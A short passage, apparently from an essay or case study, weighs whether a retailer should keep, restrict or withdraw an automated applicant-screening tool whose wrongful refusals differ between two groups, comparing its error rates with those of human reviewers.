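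The operator's ability to explain the gap matters mainly because it shows whether an investigation is likely to succeed. If the retailer can remove one input at a time and rescore old applications, a few weeks of uncertainty may be acceptable. If a supplier refuses to give the retailer access to the model, more time may not help. The retailer could still justify the tool by showing, through regular practical tests, that it made fewer mistakes in both groups than any available alternative. But without an explanation, the retailer would know little about how the tool would behave when the jobs or applicants changed, so it would have to keep testing.

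On these figures, restriction is the best choice for this retailer. The refusals are fairly easy to reverse, both teams of reviewers do worse than the tool when they work alone, and reviewing the refusals is affordable. The choice would change if the retailer found reviewers who wrongly refused only 7% of qualified applicants in the larger group and 8% in the smaller. They would make 892 such mistakes instead of 1,112, with fewer in each group and a much smaller gap between the groups. Unless they also approved many more unqualified people, the retailer should then withdraw the tool at once, even if it never learned what caused the disparity.
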